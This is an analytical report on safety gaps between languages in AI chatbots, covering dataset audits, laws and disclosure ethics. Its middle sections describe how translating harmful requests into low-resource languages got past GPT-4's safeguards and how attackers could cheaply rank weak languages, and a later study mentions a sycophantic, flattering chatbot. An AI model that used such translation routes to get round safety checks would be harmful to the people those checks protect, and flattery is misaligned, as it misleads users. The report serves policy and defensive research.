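A developer that names a language may still have tested very little in it. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) examines 20 datasets that can be used for safety training or testing. It audits their 25 Hausa, Swahili and French portions separately, because a large multilingual dataset may contain only a few hundred poorly checked examples in one of its languages.

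None of the datasets had any self-harm material in Hausa, original or translated. The Swahili self-harm material consisted only of translations that native speakers had adapted, while some of the French material was originally written in French. The material originally written in Hausa covered only hate speech and harassment. A developer could therefore test a model on a respected Hausa dataset and truthfully report a safety evaluation in Hausa without knowing how the model answers a suicidal Hausa speaker.

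The audit also found a project that had translated the same English source material into Hausa and Swahili by the same method, with one native speaker per language checking 20 samples. On the project's own scale of translation quality, the safety policies scored 93.3 in Swahili and 66.4 in Hausa, below the project's pass mark of 70. The project released the Hausa policies anyway, in a collection that presented ten African languages as similarly well covered. Hausa conversations from the same project scored 93.3, so good Hausa translations were clearly possible, but the policies needed more work than the project gave them.

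Published dataset sizes can also mislead. One test set of attacks on safeguards was described as having 986 prompts in Hausa, but only 300 were available to download. A Swahili collection of 101,014 posts combined three earlier collections that other datasets also draw on. A developer that tests a model on two of these datasets may be using some of the same posts twice, in which case the second result is weaker confirmation than it appears.

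Even a careful safety test may leave out important kinds of harm. A test in Kiswahili, to which Kenya's AI safety institute contributed, checked whether AI agents would assist with fraud or leak private information. Onuoha and colleagues consider it serious work, but it doesn't cover any of the six kinds of harm in their audit, which include self-harm, hate speech and extremism. Someone who read only that a government institute had tested Kiswahili could easily assume that the test covered these harms too.

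Some gaps depend on what researchers choose to work on, as well as on how much data exists. Swahili had original material on misinformation because researchers had collected posts around an election, while French, with far more text available, had only translations. A gap can therefore close faster than you would expect from the amount of text online.

Only one person rated each portion in the audit, and the researchers found datasets by following citations and searching, so they probably missed some. They also couldn't examine developers' private tests, so Anthropic or OpenAI may have self-harm prompts in Hausa that the audit didn't cover. Still, the results show that outsiders shouldn't assume such prompts exist just because a developer mentions the language.

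Onuoha and colleagues want developers that make a claim about a language to state how much test material they had in that language, where the material came from and who checked it. Anthropic's descriptions of its test in seven languages don't fully meet this standard. They list the languages and the kinds of harm, but not the number of prompts in each language or who translated them.

### What the industry recommends and has promised

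The strongest call for results by language comes from the developers' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In its July 2026 brief, the Forum advises against relying on a single aggregate score and recommends reporting results by language, by dialect or script where relevant, by type of harm and by the method used to provoke the harmful answer. It also says testers should report how often their raters disagreed, and check an automated grader separately in each language before relying on it.

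The brief covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Misuse gaps are most dangerous in these areas, and the Frontier Model Forum wants the test items for them to stay private. Testing in more languages makes the items harder to keep private, because every translator, translation service and annotation platform that handles a prompt could leak it. Export controls may also restrict who can see a prompt, which is a problem when the only qualified reviewer of a chemistry question in a given language lives abroad.

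Nobody can thoroughly test a model in over 7,000 languages, so the brief suggests that developers test a group of priority languages in full, test a larger group at a basic level, and set a minimum standard of safety for low-resource languages. Tests of deliberate attacks should cover more languages than ordinary use would justify, because an attacker can pick a language that hardly any of the model's users speak. Developers should also test the bare model and the finished product separately to learn whether the training or a filter failed.

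It is less clear what the public would see. The recommendation to report by language appears in advice on grading, and a developer could follow it in an internal document. The Frontier Model Forum lists standard norms for disclosure as future work, and there it calls for openness about methods and "aggregate results" while sensitive items stay private. A developer could follow both pieces of advice by giving its safety team the results for each language and publishing only an average.

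Such an arrangement is easier to defend for biological weapons than for crisis support or over-refusal, and the brief doesn't address those two. Companies that cite the brief to justify keeping a protection gap private would be stretching advice written for much more dangerous information.

Governments have also encouraged multilingual testing. At India's AI summit in February 2026, leading developers signed the voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the signatories recognized the need to strengthen models' multilingual abilities and to develop evaluations for under-represented languages and cultures. A company could keep that promise by building a test in Hausa, for example, without publishing the results. Anthropic released its three later cards in May, June and September, after the commitments, and did not restore the breakdown by language in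 any of them.

### What the law requires

None of the three main AI laws expressly requires a developer to publish that its chatbot is less safe in a particular language. The EU's law could still lead to disclosure of some gaps, but mainly in specialized systems, such as those that sort emergency patients. General consumer and product liability law may create separate duties to warn.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must publish a report with each new model that includes the languages it supports. They don't have to state how well or how safely the model works in each language, and they can list one such as Hausa without having run any safety tests in it.

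Under SB 53, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish summaries of how they assessed catastrophic risks and what they found. The law defines these as risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. If a model is much easier to misuse in some languages, that could matter to such an assessment. But the law doesn't require results by language, and developers may leave out details to protect public safety or trade secrets.

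Protection gaps fall almost entirely outside this definition. If a popular chatbot answered suicidal Ukrainian speakers badly for years, it might contribute to more than 50 deaths, but not in a single incident. SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. An ordinary user's suicide after a bad reply would not normally count as one, and the reports are exempt from public records requests.

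SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer might break this rule by claiming that its weapons safeguards work in every language when it knows they fail in one. That case would be much harder to make against a developer that published an accurate average and didn't mention individual languages.

The EU AI Act regulates high-risk systems and general-purpose models separately. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants, marks exams or decides which emergency patients need help first. Providers must give the organizations that use these systems instructions describing, where appropriate, how well the system works for the specific groups of people it is meant for. The Act doesn't mention language here, but the speakers of a language could plausibly be such a group. A hospital in Berlin would then learn from the instructions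 if its triage software worked less well for patients who write in Turkish.

The public might also learn of a language safety gap, because providers of many high-risk systems must register them in a public EU database and include the instructions, except in areas such as policing and migration. None of the three laws comes closer to requiring publication of such a gap. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until no later than December 2027 for uses such as triage and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A general chatbot is not high-risk merely because distressed people confide in it.

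The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply. Developers must keep technical documentation, including test results, for the EU's AI Office and give some information to companies that build on their models. They only have to publish a summary of the training data, which doesn't show how a model behaves.

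Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also test them for systemic risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. This duty is broader than California's because a death that a chatbot's reply helped cause could qualify as a serious incident. But the reports go to the authorities rather than the public, and a developer that finds a gap before it has harmed anyone has no incident to report. Companies can sign an EU code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories also commit to publishing summaries of their safety reports when the summaries are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. Anthropic says its compliance framework covers both this code and California's act.

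New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like California's SB 53, it targets large developers and severe harm. These developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report each safety incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, a much shorter deadline than California's usual one. The law does not require them to compare a model's safety across languages or to publish the results of such a comparison.

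## Does publication help attackers?

Since the law doesn't expressly require publication, the choice usually falls to whoever finds the gap. The most common argument for silence is that attackers read research too. A person planning a crime could learn from a paper that a model complies more readily in one language, and then write to it in that language. The argument concerns misuse gaps, and it depends on five claims:

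- Attackers do not already know which language is weak.
- Publication would tell them.
- They could get something useful from the model in that language.
- The gap would stay open long enough for them to do so.
- The added harm would outweigh the good that publication does.

The argument fails for any gap where one of these claims is false, and it is weaker where one is only partly true. For example, if half of the likely attackers already know about a gap, publishing it can only help the other half. Whether the harm outweighs the good depends on what users and developers gain from publication, but evidence bears directly on the other four claims.

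### The GPT-4 study of 2023

The best-known publication of a misuse gap is from October 2023. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 with 520 harmful requests in English and 12 other languages. GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1% of the requests in English, but it complied with 79% of them in at least one of four low-resource languages.

Later papers, including *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, often quote the 79% without mentioning that it combines four languages. The rates for the individual languages ranged from 16% to 53% and averaged about 35%. Four well-resourced languages, combined in the same way, reached 11%, so the gap was real and large. But comparing 79% with a later result for a single language exaggerates how much models have improved.

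The researchers told OpenAI about their findings before publishing. They then released nearly everything, including the names of the languages, the rate for each one and the topics on which GPT-4 failed most often. They argued that determined attackers would find the weakness sooner or later, because anyone with a translation service could repeat what they did and earlier research had shown how safety training can fail on kinds of input it did not cover. They also hoped that open discussion would bring more attention to languages that safety researchers had neglected. They don't say in their statement how much notice OpenAI had or whether it had fixed anything before publication.

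These are good reasons to publish that the weakness existed, but weaker reasons to publish a ranking of languages, because "sooner or later" may be a long time and OpenAI already had the details it needed to fix the problem. However, publishing the details also let other researchers check the result, and one team found that the danger was smaller than the headline suggested.

### How easily attackers can find a weak language

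Finding a weak language takes little money or time. In 2023 Google charged two cents to translate 1,000 characters and covered 77 low-resource languages, so translating a 100-character request into all of them would have cost about 15 cents. At the pace of Gaikwad's two-hour test of six languages, testing all 77 would take roughly a day. Shortly after the GPT-4 study came out, two other papers presented similar findings from independent work.

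Security researchers call it *rediscovery* when someone independently finds a flaw that another person has already found. If rediscovery is common, silence protects people only briefly. Older studies suggest that it was fairly rare in software. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) estimated that other people rediscovered 12.7% of the flaws in its data, with rates ranging from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for Android. According to CyberScoop, the think tank RAND put the rate for a stockpile of secret flaws at about 5.7% after one year and 40% after 14 years. At such rates, keeping quiet about a flaw would often have kept attackers ignorant of it for years.

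Many people using AI tools now find the same bugs at the same time. Willison (2026) quotes the developer Willy Tarreau, who says that reports to the security mailing list for Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, rose from two or three a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day. He says the list now gets duplicates every day, which never happened before. New Linux documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, describes several researchers finding the same bug, often on the same day. Tom's Hardware reported that Torvalds, who created Linux, considers such bugs "pretty much by definition not secret". These duplicates come from people who report bugs, so they don't show how many attackers found the same bugs, but attackers can use the same tools.

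A weak language should be even easier to rediscover than a typical software bug. A bug could be anywhere in a large program's millions of lines of code, while an attacker looking for a weak language only has to try the few hundred languages that translation software handles well. Attackers also know to start with low-resource languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of the research, describes consistent evidence that models are more vulnerable in these languages, so repeating that general warning gives attackers no new information.

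A ranked list of languages for a particular model can still save an attacker some effort. In the GPT-4 study, an attacker who picked one of the four low-resource languages at random would have succeeded with about 35% of requests, compared with 53% for one who knew which was weakest. But an attacker with no ranking who tried all four would have succeeded with 79%.

The list may be more valuable for newer models, because some, like the Grok models that Zhang and colleagues tested, don't follow the old rule of thumb. Searching for weak languages is also risky for the attacker when the model runs on the developer's computers, because he has to send many harmful requests from an account that the developer can watch and close. A published ranking lets him skip most of those requests.

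Attackers therefore mostly know the general pattern already, but they don't always know about a specific weakness in a specific model. The more specific a publication is, the more they can learn from it.

### Naming the language, the harm or the test items

Naming a language shows attackers where to begin. This helps them most when the language is one they would not have thought to try, such as a well-resourced one, and least when every earlier paper has already listed it.

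Naming the type of harm narrows an attacker's search further. A bomb-maker would find it less useful to read that a model is "somewhat less safe in language X" than that its safety failures in that language mainly involve explosives.

Test items can save attackers the most work, mainly because of the results testers attach to them. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj, 2026) describes 2,951 Albanian prompts that average fewer than nine words or word fragments. Any Albanian speaker could write similar ones. A file that also recorded which prompts had worked on which model would be far more useful to an attacker, and publishing the model's harmful replies could endanger even people who never use the model. Zaghouani and colleagues name the language and all 11 kinds of harm but release the prompts only on request.

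Testers can also choose items that would do little damage if they leaked. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a test from 313 harmful requests that a person with internet access could answer within an hour. Publishing a model's replies would therefore give criminals little that they couldn't quickly find elsewhere. Such requests can test whether a model helps with ordinary crimes, but they would be a poor test of whether it reveals rare and dangerous knowledge about biological weapons.

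### Whether the answers are any use

A model may answer a harmful request without giving any useful help. Souly and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to reproduce an example from the GPT-4 study in which the model seemed to give bomb-making instructions in Scots Gaelic. The original paper had printed only the beginning of the answer. When the Berkeley team read complete answers, they found them "generally vacuous or incoherent", with no usable information about explosives. Their experiments with other ways around safeguards suggest that techniques that stop a model from refusing also tend to make it less capable.

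*The Language Barrier* (2024) reports the same trade-off in GPT-4, whose answers to malicious requests were more often harmful in lower-resource languages but also less relevant. Yong and colleagues had noticed that the answers in their own study were less detailed than those produced by a well-known English attack. But they judged many of them coherent and on topic, and had put clearly nonsensical answers in a separate category. The dispute is therefore about how useful the remaining answers were, and one failed reproduction can't settle that for all 520 requests.

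The finding is less reassuring today because it depended on GPT-4's poor command of languages such as Scots Gaelic. The best models now answer factual questions nearly as well in Yoruba as in English, so if one of them has a misuse gap in Yoruba, its harmful answers in that language may be nearly as good as its English ones.

### Whether the 2023 gap closed

The weakness that the GPT-4 study exposed has shrunk considerably. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) tested seven newer commercial models with single translated requests in four African languages. Only DeepSeek's model gave harmful answers to more than 10% of the requests in any language, and its highest rate was 17.4%. Gaikwad's small open model averaged 9.3% across five languages. In the Stanford test, the GPT models gave unsafe answers to an average of 4.2% to 6.6% of prompts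 across ten languages.

None of these tests used both the same requests and the same way of counting as the original, and Marx and Dunaiski used only 47 requests, chosen because software had translated them well. But all the results are well below the 35% average for single languages in 2023. Longer conversations still often led to harmful answers, in English as well as in African languages. Onuoha and colleagues conclude that developers fixed the weakness that was easiest to test.

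The later studies don't show when the gap narrowed. OpenAI could have fixed most of it within weeks or taken a year, so it is unclear how long attackers had to use the published details. The evidence also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from publication, since developers might have added more multilingual training anyway.

### What happens after a software flaw becomes public

Software security has better data on timing because its researchers can observe attacks. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, used 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate users, so almost any attempt to exploit a flaw on one is an attack. They followed 328 known and secret flaws through nine short periods between November 2002 and December 2003, and saw attacks on 44.

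Flaws published without a fix drew about 0.74 more attacks per computer per day than flaws that stayed secret. The 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.4, so there was probably an increase, but its size is very uncertain. In a regression from the same study, the estimated increase was only 0.11. When the maker released a fix for a flaw that was already public, attacks fell by about 0.48 per computer per day.

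The first attack came after an average of 16 days when a fix was available, compared with 40 days when a flaw was public without one. Arora and colleagues infer that attackers study fixes to learn how the flaw works. Attackers were also using some flaws before anyone had published them, so secrecy had not stopped attackers from learning about those flaws.

Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared security flaws disclosed to everyone with flaws disclosed only to a limited group. Full disclosure led to earlier attacks on more targets but did not change the total volume of attacks. The effect was greater when many flaws were disclosed at once and defenders were busy. The same number of attacks could still do more damage by coming earlier, if defenders would have used the extra time to prepare.

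Recent figures suggest that attackers ignore most published flaws. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 495 software flaws whose exploitation became known in the first half of 2026, equal to about 1.4% of the number published in that period. The true share is probably higher, because some attacks go undetected. For 23% of the 495 flaws, Garrity found evidence of exploitation on or before the day of publication. The median delay between publication and known exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws.

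If the same pattern holds for languages, publishing a gap before it is fixed would make some attacks happen sooner, but most published gaps would attract no attackers. The delay could be much shorter than 80 days, because attackers need no special code and can use a language gap immediately. However, the developer of a hosted chatbot can update it for every user at once, whereas many computer owners go months without installing a fix.

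### Evidence of real attacks by language

There is no comparable record of criminals choosing a language because a model's safeguards were weak in it. The GPT-4 study and its successors measure only what researchers could get a model to do. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to consider how likely adversaries are to exploit languages with weaker safeguards and lists several ways they might do so, but the examples in its brief come from tests.

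This lack of reports is weak evidence that such attacks are rare. Victims and journalists usually see the result of a crime, such as a fraudulent message, and can't tell which language the criminal used with a chatbot. Gaikwad adds that databases of AI incidents rely mainly on news in English, so a large number of AI-written scams in Hausa could go almost unrecorded.

Developers could fill much of this gap in knowledge. They can see which languages people use for harmful requests, and could compare the number of such requests in a language before and after a paper names it, much as Arora and colleagues compared attacks before and after publication. They would mainly need to filter out researchers' own tests. A sudden rise in weapons requests in a language with few users would support the exploitation argument. If the numbers stayed flat after several such papers, the argument would look much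 weaker. A developer could publish this comparison without revealing any of the requests.

### Why AI may differ from software

In software, publication often helps defenders more than attackers, at least once the maker has had time to prepare a fix. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned AI researchers not to assume the same of AI. They suggest researchers ask whether attackers would learn the information anyway and whether they could use it. Researchers should also ask whether publication would bring more people to work on a defence, whether a good defence exists, and how easily it would spread.

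Publishing a software flaw tends to help defenders, because a fix often takes only weeks, removes the flaw completely and reaches many users automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse more often exploits ordinary social habits, which are much harder to change. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and people can't easily stop recognising each other by voice. The defenders in such cases are often large technology companies with many AI researchers, who may not need a paper to learn about a problem. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

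They also say that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who have enough skill to use a discovery but not enough to make it. For a language gap this zone is narrow, because using the gap takes almost the same skills as finding it. But many people who could find a weak language would never look for one, and they might learn of it from a headline.

Supporters of openness made their case in 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a system that could write fake news, and published its code, arguing that malicious people could easily build their own and that defenders needed to study the threat. Two master's students at Brown University recreated GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe answer that the most capable attackers are only part of the danger, since many other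 attackers lack the skill or computing power to repeat such work.

They also reject the excuse that another team will publish the same thing soon. Researchers should instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. This matters for language gaps because so many people can find them. If every team publishes a full ranking because it expects another team to do so anyway, attackers will always have an up-to-date list, even though each team added very little to it.

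However, a language gap is more like a software flaw than like voice fraud, because it is a defect in a product whose maker can work on it. Shevlane and Dafoe were mainly concerned with AI being used as a tool against society. Unlike a software flaw, though, a language gap may take new training data and native speakers to repair, and a repair that works for one kind of request may miss another. So the balance between helping attackers and helping defenders probably lies somewhere between that for software flaws and that for the cases that worried Shevlane and Dafoe.

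Their assumption that large companies will discover problems themselves is also weaker here. A developer may never have tested its model in Hausa, so a Hausa-speaking researcher could easily know of a weakness that the developer doesn't. A private report would be enough to inform that developer, but other companies' models may have the same weakness, and publication would alert those companies too.

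### Open models, weapons and crimes against the speakers

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can publish a safer version later, but they can't change or recall the copies people already have. Shevlane and Dafoe mention a similar problem with locks. In 2003 a researcher published a flaw in the master-key systems of large buildings, and the only complete remedy was to replace the systems. Locksmiths accused the researcher of irresponsibility. A misuse gap in an open-weight model could likewise stay open for as long as anyone uses the model, which seems a strong reason not to publish the gap.

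But criminals who can run an open model rarely need a language gap, because they can download one that has been trained not to refuse and write to it in English. Souly and colleagues used such a model, a version of Mixtral called Dolphin, to produce examples of high-quality harmful answers. The gap matters more when a business or clinic offers the public a chatbot built on an open model, because outsiders can write to the chatbot but can't replace its model. The operator can add a filter or switch models, but only if it learns about the gap. Publication may therefore do less harm and more good for open-weight models than one would expect, given that these models can't be recalled.

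The case for secrecy is strongest for weapons. The risk depends partly on whether a model refuses, but also on how much its answers help. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to measure whether the answers let someone do more than they could with other resources. Many answers would not, like the useless ones about explosives. Where they would, the ease of rediscovering the weakness is less reassuring, because publication could do harm by reaching just one capable person who would not have searched for it.

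Suppose that publishing that a model is less safe in one language raised the yearly chance of a successful biological attack from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, and that such an attack would kill 100,000 people. That would add ten expected deaths a year, although almost every year would pass without an attack. No honeypot or incident database could detect a change that small, so a lack of recorded attacks can't show that publication is safe. Speakers of that language would also gain little from the warning, because the victims could live anywhere.

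Fraud and harassment aimed at the speakers themselves are different. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites research in which models produced more toxic text in languages with fewer resources. Other researchers used models to judge text in 28 languages and found that the models had difficulty recognising subtle abuse. A harasser may therefore be able to generate abusive messages with one model and get them past a filter that relies on another.

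Local criminals learn little from a paper that says a model is less safe in their language, because they will notice in ordinary use whether a chatbot helps them. A foreign gang could learn more. If AI lets it write convincing messages in any language, a report that a model readily writes fraudulent bank messages in Khmer might influence whom it targets next. But the likely victims are also best placed to use the warning. A Cambodian bank that learns of this weakness can tell its customers that a well-written message in Khmer is no longer a sign that the sender is genuine.

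## Do users have a right to know?

The Cambodian bank can warn its customers only if someone tells it about the weakness. Supporters of publication often say that the people affected are entitled to this information, even if it helps some attackers. They appeal to autonomy, because people cannot consent to a concealed risk; to fairness, because speakers of different languages who pay the same price deserve the same protection; and to prevention, because informed users can avoid harm. These arguments don't all support the same disclosures, and none of them supports disclosing some gaps.

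### Autonomy

The principle that people must agree to the risks they run is most developed in medicine. The Belmont Report (1979), a founding text of American research ethics, makes consent depend on information, comprehension and voluntariness. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must disclose material risks, meaning those that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant. Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, faced a 9 to 10% chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth, and her doctor did not tell her. The court added that whether a risk is material does not depend on percentages alone.

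Some language safety gaps would easily pass this test. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* cites research in which GPT-OSS-20B, answering in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for people. Anyone about to follow such advice would want to know about the gap. Few people would care about a half-point difference in how often a model refuses to write an insulting joke. Autonomy therefore supports a right to know about large, well-measured safety gaps in serious matters, but not about every difference.

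Users can't easily find these gaps themselves, and asking the model doesn't help. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) asked models which languages they supported, wording the question 20 different ways. Llama 4 Maverick's answers ranged from one language to 183. When models had weak support for a language, they usually gave a wrong answer instead of refusing, so the chatbot seemed to the user to be working.

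Comparing a chatbot company to a doctor is much more convincing when someone asks about a drug dose or suicide than when they want help with a cover letter. Someone asking about a drug dose or suicide may be relying on the answer as heavily as a patient relies on a doctor. For a cover letter, it is fair to object that doctors act on a patient's body, while people choose a chatbot as they choose any other product, usually without knowing how well it works for customers like them.

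If a developer has never tested its model's safety in Hausa, that fact also matters to someone asking the model about a drug dose in that language, even though the developer has no bad result to conceal. Respect for autonomy would therefore require a developer to disclose the serious protection gaps it knows about and the languages in which it has done no safety testing. Attackers would learn little from the list of untested languages.

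### Duties to warn

Product liability law gives manufacturers a similar duty. In *T.H. v. Novartis Pharmaceuticals Corporation* (2017), the California Supreme Court said that drug makers must warn of side effects that are "known or reasonably knowable". If the same standard applied to chatbots, a developer that never tested in Hausa would still have the duty, because a basic test takes only hours. How far product liability covers a chatbot's answers is still in dispute. A new EU directive, which applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, expressly includes software. Under the directive, courts must consider the specific needs of the group a product is meant for, and speakers of a language could be such a group.

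In *Ramirez v. Plough, Inc.* (1993), the California Supreme Court held that Plough, an aspirin manufacturer, had no duty to warn in Spanish, because state and federal rules required only English. In March 1986, a mother who could read only Spanish had given her son, not yet four months old, three tablets of Plough's St. Joseph Aspirin for Children. He developed Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that studies had linked to aspirin, and it left him severely disabled. The package warned of the syndrome in English. Plough had advertised the product in Spanish, though the mother had not seen the advertisements. Advocate Magazine's *When that which is supposed to heal, does more harm than good* still gave the holding as California law in 2020.

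Some of the court's reasons don't apply to chatbots. People in the United States speak more than 148 languages, a manufacturer can't tell who will buy a given box, and an insert in dozens of languages might be so bulky that readers couldn't find their own. A chatbot can show one short notice in the language of the user's message. However, the court also thought legislatures were better placed than judges to weigh the costs and draw a clear line, and that reason applies equally to chatbots.

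Another difference favors chatbot users. The aspirin was equally dangerous whatever language the mother read, but a chatbot with a protection gap is a worse product for some customers, who may not have been warned in any language.

The court left open whether a company would be liable for foreign-language advertising that misled customers about risks. In a separate opinion, Justice Mosk argued that an advertisement misleads if it praises a drug in one language and the company makes no reasonable effort to warn readers of that language. By this reasoning, a company that promotes its chatbot in Hausa as a health adviser has a stronger duty to warn Hausa speakers than a company whose model happens to answer in Hausa.

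Consumer law can treat an omission as misleading. Article 7 of the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005) forbids traders to omit material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, if the omission is likely to change that decision. If a trader deals with customers in a language foreign to the trader's own country and promises them after-sales service, the directive also forbids offering that service only in another language without clearly telling them beforehand.

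In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983) also covers misleading omissions, which the Commission judges from the viewpoint of the group the seller is addressing. But in *International Harvester* (1984) the Commission distinguished half-truths from silence. It found that a tractor maker's silence about a fuel hazard was unfair but not deceptive, because the company had made no statement that the omission made misleading. Advertising a reassuring safety average while knowing that the model is far less safe in one language is closer to a half-truth than making no safety claims. A complaint under any of these rules would need evidence that the gap is large enough to affect a customer's decision in order to succeed.

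### Fairness

A Hausa speaker pays the same subscription as an English speaker. Companies that build on a model may pay more to serve Hausa speakers, since developers usually charge by the token and the same text can take more tokens in a poorly covered language. Developers also offer their models to these customers. Yong and colleagues looked at 24 top-ranking models with published system reports. Twenty supported many languages, but only five of the developers reported safety training and adversarial testing in several languages.

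Companies often charge one price for uneven service, and making a model safe in a language with few speakers costs more per user. A mobile phone network may charge the same in a mountain village with a weak signal as in a city. But mobile networks publish coverage maps, so villagers can check the coverage before they sign a contract.

Fairness is mainly a reason to fix the gap in safety between languages. If a developer only tells Hausa speakers that they have less protection, they remain less protected. Weakening the safeguards in English could make the languages equal, but it would help nobody. Disclosure serves fairness by letting people show that they are treated unequally, as patients can with pulse oximeters that read less accurately on dark skin. Without results by language, speakers have little evidence to show a regulator. English speakers have the same claim when a model is least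 safe in English.

### What a speaker could do with a warning

People who speak several languages can switch, and many already do. Among the 784 participants in *RealityTest* (2026), most of those whose main language was Hindi used AI in English, while Spanish speakers used Spanish. *Beyond Bilingual* (2026) observed students in Curaçao and Aruba, where people use four languages in daily life. The students wrote to a chatbot mostly in English, perhaps because they expected it to handle the local creole, Papiamentu, badly. But the chatbot opened in English, which may have led some of them to reply in English. A warning would be least useful to people who have already switched. Switching is harder for someone in distress, who may not have the words in a second language.

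Users who want to switch to a safer product need results for the language they use. Yong and colleagues reanalyzed harmlessness scores for several older models in ten languages. ChatGPT averaged 85.6 and Google's PaLM 2 averaged 82.2, but in Bengali ChatGPT scored 62.6 and PaLM 2 scored 78.1. A Bengali speaker who chose by the average would have picked the model that was less safe in Bengali.

A speaker can also keep using the chatbot for letters and homework but ask a nurse about medicines, or call a crisis line instead of confiding in the chatbot. Speakers can complain together and demand a fix, which may work better than acting alone.

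Many people have none of these options. Someone who speaks only Hausa, lives far from a clinic and has one free chatbot on a cheap phone may gain nothing from a warning except worry. The usual reply is that institutions can act for such people. A clinic in northern Nigeria could have a nurse check the chatbot's answers, or limit the chatbot to appointments. A school could choose another model, a business could add a filter, and a regulator could demand tests. This is a good reply when an institution provides the chatbot, but these measures do little for someone using a consumer app alone.

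Even people who have other sources of advice may choose badly after a warning. Suppose 1,000 Hausa speakers ask a chatbot medical questions, and 80 of them get unsafe answers while 700 get useful ones. A general warning that made 200 of them stop asking would prevent about 16 unsafe answers and lose about 140 useful ones. Most of those 200 people will be better off if they ask a nurse instead, but they may well be worse off if they ask nobody. A warning only about drug doses would keep most of the useful answers.

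### Whether warnings change behavior

Warnings on ordinary products have a moderate effect. *The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (2017) combined 243 results from 66 articles. Labels about using a product safely had a correlation of 0.39 with behavior, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Labels urging people to cut down or stop had a correlation of 0.18. Telling chatbot users to check doses with a nurse is advice on safe use, so it may work better than telling them not to use the chatbot in Hausa.

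Warning labels on AI have had mixed results. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a trial in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to agree with them. Some saw no label, and others saw one of three permanent banners. The first said only that they were talking to an AI, the second said that it tended to flatter, and the third added how this could affect them. The plain AI label changed none of the measured perceptions. The two labels that mentioned flattery lowered trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, a small effect, and made people slightly less willing to return. They had little effect on how much its advice influenced people. A similar label about language could discourage people from using a helpful tool without protecting those who keep using it.

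*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) is more encouraging. It randomly assigned people to see a warning or no warning before they talked to a model that was trying to change their views, and the warning gave some protection. But resisting a chatbot that is trying to persuade you may be easier than noticing what a sympathetic reply has left out.

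Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people a deliberate mix of good and bad advice from GPT-4o on two kinds of problem. Some also saw a sentence reminding them to verify the information. The reminder helped people follow good advice and reject bad advice on logic questions from a law school entrance test, but not when they estimated the number of beans in a jar. Two other, more elaborate interventions mostly made people rely less on the model, whether or not it was right.

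In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera et al. (2023) tested warnings that tell people where a model is weak, as a language warning would. They had 225 people classify hotel reviews, satellite images or photographs of birds. Some had no AI, some saw an AI's answers, and some also learned which kinds of item the AI often got wrong. This last group was more accurate than people with no AI in two of the three tasks. It was not significantly more accurate overall than people who saw only the AI's answers, though with about 25 people per group the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The clearest benefit came with two similar woodpeckers that the AI confused. People who saw only its answers did worse on these birds than people with no AI, but people who also knew about the weakness did not.

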